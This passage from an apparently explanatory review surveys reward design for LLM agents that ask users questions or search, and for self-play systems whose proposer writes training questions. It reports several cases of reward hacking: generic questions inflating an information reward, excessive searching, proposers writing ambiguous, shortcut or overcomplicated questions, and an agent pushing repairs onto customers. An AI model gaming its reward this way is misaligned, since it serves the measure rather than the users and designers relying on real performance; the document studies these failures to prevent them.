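The researchers tested the method on three sets of tasks. UserGym has eight environments, with tasks such as planning a trip or guessing what the user is thinking of. In ColBench, the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description. In τ²-Bench, it handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The table gives the average of 13 scores from these tasks.

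| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best of three earlier training methods | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Both rewards, no gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Both rewards, with the gate | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The information reward alone helped one model a little and left the other slightly worse than with no training. This agrees with another result in *InfoPO*, that an agent needs a minimum amount of information to identify the user's goal reliably. For example, it needs at least 2.25 bits to pick the right goal out of eight with 90% success. But an agent can collect more than the minimum and still do the job badly.

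With the gate, the average was 11% above the best earlier method for one model and 16% for the other. In programming, the 7-billion-parameter model fully solved 42.6% of the tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best earlier method. In customer service, it led by only about one percentage point.

### Testing whether vague questions earn more

To test for the "open-question reward hacking" mentioned earlier, the researchers compared targeted questions, which request a specific item such as an order number, with generic openers like "Could you tell me more?" They did this for agents trained with and without the gate.

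| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation of information reward with response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Advantage of targeted questions at similar response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
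| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The agent without the gate showed signs of this reward hacking. Generic questions earned more on average than targeted ones, and the conversations became longer. With the gate, targeted questions earned more, and their advantage was larger when the researchers compared turns with responses of similar length. The gate seems to prevent most of the reward hacking, although the appendix does not report how much results varied between training runs.

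The labels only roughly indicate which questions are wasteful. The generic category includes "How can I help you today?", which is a sensible way to begin a customer-service conversation, and the reply should change what the agent does next. The targeted category could include a request for an order number the customer has already given. In a separate analysis of the customer-service tasks, the researchers classed repeated questions and invalid commands as meaningless. These received an average reward of 0.017, compared with 0.380 for good actions, so the reward discourages simple repetition.

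Performance also depended on β, which sets the weight on information. It was stable for β between 0.1 and 0.5 but significantly worse at 2.0. With T = 0.5 and outcomes that differ as much as possible, a β of 0.5 gives the information reward about 13% of the weight of the task reward, while 2.0 gives it 54%. At the higher setting, the agent has a strong reason to keep asking even when the task reward shows which attempts worked.

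### When agents stop learning from their questions

Rewarding only the final result can cause under-asking, as it did in the grid worlds. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied how this happens in language models. In MediQ, one of their tasks, the agent reads a short description of a patient, questions a simulated patient, and chooses an answer to a medical question. The researchers counted the new facts that each question brought out. As training on final answers continued, the agents kept asking questions and the reward rose, but the questions brought out no more new facts than before, and sometimes fewer.

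The researchers then replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before training and from 61% to 55.5% after training. Training therefore improved accuracy by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points with "Unknown" replies, so the whole improvement could have come from better guesses based on the initial description. The trained agent also stuck more closely to its first judgement. A designer who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the agent had learned to question patients.

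Zou and colleagues call this "information self-locking" and give two reasons for it. The first, as in the two-box example, is that training does little to favour good questions until the agent can use the replies. The second is that an agent whose questions bring out nothing new gets no practice in using replies. To check the first, they kept the agent's questions the same but had a stronger model or a fixed rule interpret the replies. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with success.

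Their theory expresses the trap as two limits on what one training step can achieve. Let I measure how much the agent's questions would help an ideal reasoner, and C how much the agent's own confidence in the truth rises as it hears the replies. Under several technical assumptions, and apart from smaller terms,

increase in I ≤ η·α·C

increase in C ≤ η·(β₁·I + β₂·C)

where η is the size of the step and the other Greek letters are positive constants. If I and C are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly. The agent may eventually escape, but it will take many steps.

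The proposed remedy, AREW, redistributes credit within each attempt. It marks a question as good if the reply reveals new evidence and bad if it does not. It can also mark each change in the agent's beliefs as good or bad, depending on whether the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose. If an attempt has three good questions and two bad ones, each good question gains λ/3 in credit and each bad one loses λ/2, where λ sets the strength of the correction. These adjustments add up to zero, so the agent can't collect more credit just by asking more questions, as it could under a flat answer reward. However, a question that brings out a new but irrelevant fact might still count as good.

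Using both kinds of mark raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MediQ from 50.5% under ordinary training to 61.25%. The earlier test with "Unknown" gave 61% for ordinary training, so it evidently used a different version or setting. Success rose from 21.3% to 42.3% on the harder set of troubleshooting tasks and from 18.3% to 80.3% in one game about inferring a user's preferences. Zou and colleagues report improvements in 27 of 28 comparisons.

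In the preference game, reversing 10% of the marks at random lowered the method's score from 80.3% to 40%, but reversing 20% lowered it only to 65%. With half of them reversed, the marks carried no information, yet the score was 30.3%. The paper's theory predicts no benefit from random marks, so these differences suggest that results vary widely between training runs. The gains of 20 points or more are convincing, but the smaller ones could be due to chance.

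An agent trained on a phone company's customer-service tasks learned a different shortcut. It could fix a fault with its own tools or ask the simulated customer to change settings on the phone. Under ordinary training, it increasingly asked the customer to make the repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that required the agent's tools remained hard. The shortcut also relied on a customer who would patiently carry out one instruction after another. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 training steps.

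### Needless searches

A search engine will answer any number of queries, and agents that use one often search too much. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer factual questions and rewarded it only for the final answer. Within 50 training steps, it was searching on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

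The same kind of reward therefore led to too few useful questions in one setting and too many searches in another. A likely reason is that a search result often contains the answer, so even a model that uses evidence poorly benefits from searching, and the model is not penalized for searching.

Not every search agent follows this path. In *WebSeer* (2025), the agent used tools too little at first, then too much, and then more selectively. *ModalSearcher* (2026) reports that repeated searches declined over 110 steps of reinforcement learning. Its agent had a maximum number of turns, and if attempts that reached the limit earned less reward, the limit would have penalized wasted searches.

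Tang and colleagues tried to curb excessive searching with a fixed penalty per search. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. The agent had learned to avoid searches it needed. The right amount of searching also changed during training, because the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

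Their own method sets the penalty separately for each question. The model makes some attempts with search switched off and others with it on. If at least two attempts without search are correct, the program treats searching as unnecessary, and the penalty for N searches is α·N. If none of those attempts is correct but some with search are, the penalty is

α·max(0, N − N_min)

where N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt. In all other cases there is no penalty. *LightSearcher* (2025) uses a similar baseline, the fewest tool calls that led to a correct answer in earlier attempts.

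Comparing attempts with and without search gives a rough measure of the value of information for the current model. The measure is rough because a lucky guess after one search can set N_min too low, which penalizes searches that other attempts need. To protect the agent further, Tang and colleagues apply the penalty only to fully correct answers and introduce it only after accuracy has stopped improving.

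On seven sets of questions, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 45.8% correctly with an average of 1.13 searches, compared with 43.6% and 1.89 for the most accurate earlier method. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 48.7% correctly, against 49.8% for that method, but used fewer than half as many searches. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory. The timing of the penalty mattered more than its exact form. Applying it from the start reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 40.9%.

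### What simulated users leave out

A fixed penalty reasonably accounts for computing time, but the burden of a question on a person depends on their patience, and a simulated user may keep answering indefinitely. Most questions on Instagram went unanswered, whereas the simulated users in these experiments are there to reply, so training with them gives the agent little experience of being ignored.

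*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with simulated ones. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same agent that served 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Four models built to imitate people gave lower rates, but the researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

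The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to complain when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

These differences can distort what an agent learns about asking. The agent has little reason to learn to ask for details if simulated users volunteer them all, and little reason to stop asking if they answer every question willingly. These effects are opposed, so it is hard to predict whether the agent will ask too little or needlessly overall.

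Because of the second effect, the strategy that works best in training can work less well with real users. Suppose an agent would satisfy a user 50% of the time without asking anything, 80% of the time after one question, and 85% after two. A simulated user answers both questions, so the agent learns to ask both. If 10% of real users give up at each question, the agent succeeds 72% of the time with one question (0.9 × 0.8) but only 69% with two (0.81 × 0.85).

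Zhou and colleagues found that the benchmark's automatic success score was almost unrelated to people's ratings of the conversations. People rated how many questions the agent had asked and how much effort the answers took, along with other qualities. They also judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful. An agent that trains on the score alone may therefore get little information about whether its questions annoyed anyone.

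Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

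The results in *InfoPO* also depend on the simulated user. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 in that role raised the agent's average customer-service score from 0.173 to 0.215. That gain is larger than the method's lead over earlier training methods on the same tasks. The method may still train agents to ask better questions, but those tasks provide little evidence of how much it would help people.

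Simulators are still useful for comparing rewards because they can answer thousands of questions for little money and let researchers give every agent the same user. Researchers can also use them to find faults such as the preference for generic questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way. Their participants were acting out assigned roles, though, so even they may have been more patient than customers with a real flight to change.

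## Language models that write their own questions

Developers often train language models on questions with checkable answers, and people usually have to write or collect those questions. In self-play training, a model writes them instead. A proposer writes a question and a solver tries several times to answer it, and both learn from rewards. The proposer corresponds to the agent in the earlier designs and the solver to the oracle. But a question here is useful if practising on it improves the solver, since nobody needs the answer for its own sake.

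The proposer's reward usually depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. If the reward is s, the proposer does best by asking trivial questions, such as what 1 + 1 is. If the reward is 1 − s, it does best by asking questions that the solver never gets right, including ones that make no sense or come with the wrong answer.

### Rewarding difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a compromise. The reward is

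r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

because the solver learns little from a question that it always or never gets right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead give the highest reward to questions in the middle:

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

| Success rate | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
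| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler rule for coding problems, in which the reward is 1 if the solver passes some but not all of the tests.

Zhao and colleagues write that questions of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to questions that the solver gets right only once. Chance softens this. With eight attempts, a question that the solver has a probability p of getting right earns an average of

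(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

because there is no reward if all eight attempts fail. This is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A question with a 5% chance of success still earns 0.29, more than one with an 80% chance, which earns 0.20.

The convexity argument from the two-box example does not rule out these rewards, because they depend on the solver's attempts and not on the proposer's reported beliefs. In Absolute Zero, a single network is both proposer and solver, but it has no incentive to fail deliberately as the solver, because the solver is rewarded for correct answers.

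However, a success rate doesn't show whether a question is difficult or its answer is a matter of chance. If the proposer asks how a coin landed, the solver guesses correctly about half the time. The question then earns about 0.5 under the first formula and close to the maximum of 1 under the second, but the solver learns nothing by practising on it. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) describes 1 − s as a common reward for difficulty and proposes rewarding the proposer for where its questions move the solver, which is closer to the goal of improving the solver.

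### Checking the questions

Absolute Zero reduces the problem by asking only about short Python programs. The solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that matches some examples. Python calculates the outputs, so the proposer cannot supply a wrong answer by mistake. Each program must run without errors, avoid certain risky packages, and give the same output twice. A proposal that fails these checks receives a reward of −1. Running a program twice is a weak test for randomness, since a program that printed a coin toss would pass half the time unless another rule blocked it.

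R-Zero's questions are about mathematics, and it has no program to supply the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer in ten attempts as correct. Here s is the share of attempts that agree with that answer. The reward therefore measures how much the solver's answers disagree, and they can disagree because a question is ambiguous rather than hard. For example, if the proposer asks "How many months have 28 days?" and the solver answers "1" five times and "12" five times, the proposer earns the full reward. The proposer earns nothing if the solver gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

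Before training the solver, Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. They argue that very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or badly posed. The filter would remove a question that produced ten different answers but keep the one about months.

The proposer's reward also includes a penalty for repetition. A program groups similarly worded questions in the same batch, and each question's reward falls by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 100, each of 30 near-copies loses 0.3, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. The proposer can still repeat a problem in different words or in the next batch. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the same penalty and also gives its highest reward at 50% agreement.

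Huang and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.57 | 26.34 |
| Solver only, with an untrained proposer | 45.01 | 28.52 |
| Full method without the repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| Full method without the filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
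| Full method | 49.07 | 31.15 |

Without the repetition penalty, the trained proposer was barely better than an untrained one, so the reward for difficulty evidently helped only if something stopped the proposer from asking the same thing repeatedly. Removing the filter eliminated almost all of the improvement on the general benchmarks. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues report a mathematics score of 49.93 for the full method. On three other models, training the proposer added only 1.5 to 1.8 points in mathematics.

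In Absolute Zero the proposer's reward mattered even less. Zhao and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 when they trained only the solver. The proposer normally sees past questions, with instructions to write something different, and removing those questions lowered the full method's score to 43.8. Showing the proposer past questions therefore raised the score more than rewarding it for difficulty did, at least on the one model they tested.

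The proposer in that experiment still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared a network. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), a solver trained with a frozen proposer soon stopped improving. The paper attributes this to the questions not becoming harder or more varied.

### Questions without a single right answer

R-Zero's improvements did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score peaked at 49.07 after 45 training steps and fell to 46.52 by step 60. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after 15 steps. Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to decline later, but all the models eventually declined.

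One danger is that a solver can learn to answer faulty questions consistently. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the check on Python programs. They gave the proposer a reward of 1 − s and rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement among its attempts. With the check, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded for agreement. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards.

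Without the check, the proposer wrote programs that had no single definite output. Some depended on the order in which Python lists the items in a set, which can change between runs. For example, a program that puts "cat" and "dog" in a set and then lists them may print either word first, so the solver can lose its reward for a reasonable prediction. Other programs depended on how Python displays decimals, or had side effects.

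When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its answers became almost unanimous and almost always wrong within about 200 steps. This happened faster when the proposer's reward came from the programs' real outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner questions, which made it easier for the solver's answers to agree.

To separate the effects of ambiguity from those of the rewards, they repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. Without the check, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. In this language, rewarding correct answers was enough to prevent collapse, but rewarding agreement was not.

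A few faulty questions can be hard to notice from test accuracy. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that failed the Python check, test accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 67.4% under the strict check. But the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% let through, but only 0.4% with 40%. In another run, the researchers kept the check strict for 150 steps before letting 5% through. Accuracy ended at 48.1%, much worse than when they let 5% through from the beginning, so these figures may vary a good deal between runs.

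### Valid questions that teach nothing

Pu and colleagues conclude that the check on what enters training matters more than the reward. Their evidence is strong for ambiguous questions, but a valid question can still be pointless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They argue that during long training runs, the proposer learns to exploit its reward by writing artificially complicated problems that do not help the solver improve.

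One remedy gives the model a third role besides proposing and solving problems. As the guide, it scores each new problem on how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems and how clean and natural it is. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each. The designer has to supply the target problems, just as they have to choose the matter when rewarding forecasts. The proposer could also learn to exploit the guide's judgement, since the guide is a language model.

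In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, the proposer wrote arithmetic puzzles and ended up making them all at one hard level. A small bonus for variety did not prevent this. The solver's accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training, and its accuracy fell as training with the proposer continued.

Penalizing faulty questions can also backfire. In one *Search Self-play* (2025) run, the proposer received a negative reward for formatting errors and stopped producing valid questions. Its average reward settled at about −0.1, but the solver's reward still rose because the solver was overfitting to a pool of old questions. Absolute Zero trained successfully with larger penalties, so penalties do not always have this effect. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) avoids negative rewards by multiplying scores for validity, a correct answer and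 useful structure, so an invalid problem earns zero. It also reports that rewarding structure worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate.

### Search questions that needed no search

Self-play can also train agents that use a search engine. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer starts with a passage of text, can search for more, and writes a question that should take a certain number of steps, or "hops", to answer. Each hop should require new information. The proposer's reward depends on how difficult the solver finds the question.

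In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this training with two models. One model wrote 20,201 questions labelled as needing at least two hops, but it ran a search before writing in only one case. The starting passage already contained the answer to 96.4% of these questions. A stronger model wrote 84.7% of its multi-hop questions without searching, and the starting passage contained the answer to 83.9%.

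One question, labelled as three-hop, was "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?" The expected answwas "Abelian", which the starting passage stated directly. The question is also faulty, because "abelian" is a property of the fundamental group, and the group itself depends on G. If the solver gives a more sensible answer and is marked wrong, the proposer's reward goes up. Another question, labelled as four-hop, asked where a battalion had landed, and the passage named the beach.

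The reward could not detect these shortcuts because the solver saw the question without the passage, and an obscure fact can be hard to find even if a single sentence contains it. The label therefore showed the kind of question the designer had requested, not what answering it required.

### Rewarding the need for evidence

Qian and colleagues give the proposer a chain of facts from Wikidata, a public database, along with a passage about each item in the chain. One chain leads from a lighthouse to the island of Abruka and then to Estonia. The proposer has to write a question that starts from the first item and has the last item as its answer. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) also built questions from a graph of facts but kept a reward for difficulty. Qian and colleagues replaced that reward with a measure of whether the answer depends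 on the evidence.

A separate, frozen model calculates how likely it finds the expected answer. For an answer A made of |A| tokens, a question q and some passages c, the score is

ℓ(A | q, c) = (1/|A|) Σ log π(aₜ | q, c, a₍<t₎)

where π is the frozen model's probability for each token aₜ, given the tokens before it. For a one-hop question, the gain is

g = ℓ(A | q, c_search) − ℓ(A | q, ∅)

where c_search is what a search for the question finds, and ∅ means that the model sees no passages and must rely on memory. Suppose the answer is one token long. If its probability is 0.05 from memory and 0.9 with the passages, the gain is log(0.9/0.05), or 2.89. If the model already gives it a probability of 0.8, the gain is only 0.12. An unrecorded coin toss earns nothing, because no passage makes the right result more likely.

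For a question with several hops, the gain is

g = ℓ(A | q, c_full) − max ℓ(A | q, b)

where c_full contains all the passages in the chain, and b is one of several shortcuts. The model may answer from memory, from the starting passage, from a single search, or from any one of the chain's other passages. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all the passages and 0.3 with the best shortcut, the gain is 1.10. If one passage is enough to raise it to 0.9, the gain is zero.

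The part of the reward that depends on this gain is

3 × tanh(max(0, g)/3)

which is close to g when the gain is small and never exceeds 3. The proposer receives it only if the question passes every format check and the answer appears in a suitable passage. For a question with several hops, that means a passage other than the starting one. It can also earn up to 0.2 for good formatting.

Two of Qian and colleagues' cases show why the shortcuts matter. In one, comparison with the starting passage lowered the gain from 1.42 to −0.95 for a question about Lake Ontario whose answer was "Saint Lawrence", so the question received no reward for its evidence. In the other, checking each passage separately lowered the gain from 9.75 to −0.12.

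### What the experiments found

Training had three rounds, each with 50 updates to the proposer and 50 to the solver. Qian and colleagues then tested the solvers on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Dr. Free's average accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 32.6% for Dr. Zero. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.1% and 37.2%. Most of the improvement was on questions that required several facts. On Bamboogle, one such benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 34.4%, while on Natural Questions, which asks simpler questions, it fell from 39.7% to 38.0%. All three runs at each size beat Dr. Zero's published average, though Dr. Zero's figures come from a single run.

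The method was also faster, because measuring difficulty requires the solver to attempt every question several times, whereas the frozen model only has to read the expected answer. For the smaller model, 50 updates to the proposer took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88.

The next table shows the smaller model's average accuracy after changes to the method.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
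| Difficulty reward instead of the gain | 34.3% |
| Both rewards | 34.0% |
| No chains of facts, so the proposer searches for itself | 33.5% |
| Untrained proposer | 30.6% |
| No comparison with a single search | 36.0% |
| No comparison with memory | 33.0% |
| No comparison with separate passages in the chain | 32.1% |
| No comparison with the starting passage | 31.6% |

Training the proposer made a difference of 6.9 points here, much more than in Absolute Zero. But the gain appeared only when the reward penalized a nearly complete list of shortcuts. Removing any of the last three comparisons made the reward worse than the difficulty reward it replaced, probably because the proposer switched to whichever shortcut was no longer penalized.

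The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer 100 multi-hop questions from each method, using one shortcut at a time. The table shows how often it found the expected answer.

| Questions from | Memory | Starting passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Chains with a difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

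The difference is large, but the test measures the same shortcuts that Dr. Free's reward penalizes. It also counts a question as free of shortcuts if the question is too confusing to answer. The higher benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that the questions were useful for training.

Some of the paper's example questions are flawed. One asks, "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?", with the answer "Walker family". The question is ungrammatical, and it is hard to see what a search agent would gain from knowing the answer. A three-hop question asks who created the James Bond novels and has an airport named after him in an Olympic athlete's country. Many people could answer "Ian Fleming" without knowing about the athlete or the airport.

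### Why the model is frozen

As with the separate predictor in the two-box example, the proposer cannot get more reward by pretending to know less than it does, because training the proposer does not change the frozen model. The reward in *InfoPO* lacks this protection because it uses the agent's own probabilities.

Dr. Free's proposer can, however, make it appear that the frozen model doesn't know an answer by wording the question vaguely. If it describes Estonia vaguely enough, the model's probability of giving the answer from memory falls, and the passages may then make the answer obvious. One-hop questions have some protection because the search uses the proposer's wording, so a vague question will probably find the wrong passages. A multi-hop question comes with the right passages however badly the proposer words it. The comparisons with single passages help, but they cannot ensure that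 the question makes sense by itself.

A frozen model also falls behind the solver as the solver learns, so the proposer can keep earning rewards for questions that the solver can already answer. Qian and colleagues therefore replace the frozen model with the latest solver after each round. When they kept the original model for a second round, the solver's reward on training questions was higher than with the replacement, but its score on separate test questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. They suggest that the proposer had learned to write questions that suited the old model and were too easy for the solver. With the replacement, the test score hardly changed, from 0.378 to 0.373.

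Replacing the model could in principle give the proposer an incentive to limit what the solver learns, because later questions would then have larger gains. But the proposer's reward for each question depends only on the current frozen model, and the solver still earns its own reward for correct answers.

The reward also measures how likely an answer is, not whether it is true. Suppose a passage contains a mistake. The frozen model may give the false answer a probability of 0.01 from memory and 0.9 after reading the passage, a gain of 4.5 and a reward of 2.7. A true answer that was already very likely from memory would earn almost nothing. The proposer can therefore earn most where the text contradicts a correct answer the model would give from memory, and the solver earns its reward for repeating the mistake. Taking the answers from Wikidata makes this less likely, since the database and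 the passage would both have to be wrong, but the frozen model still cannot detect the error.
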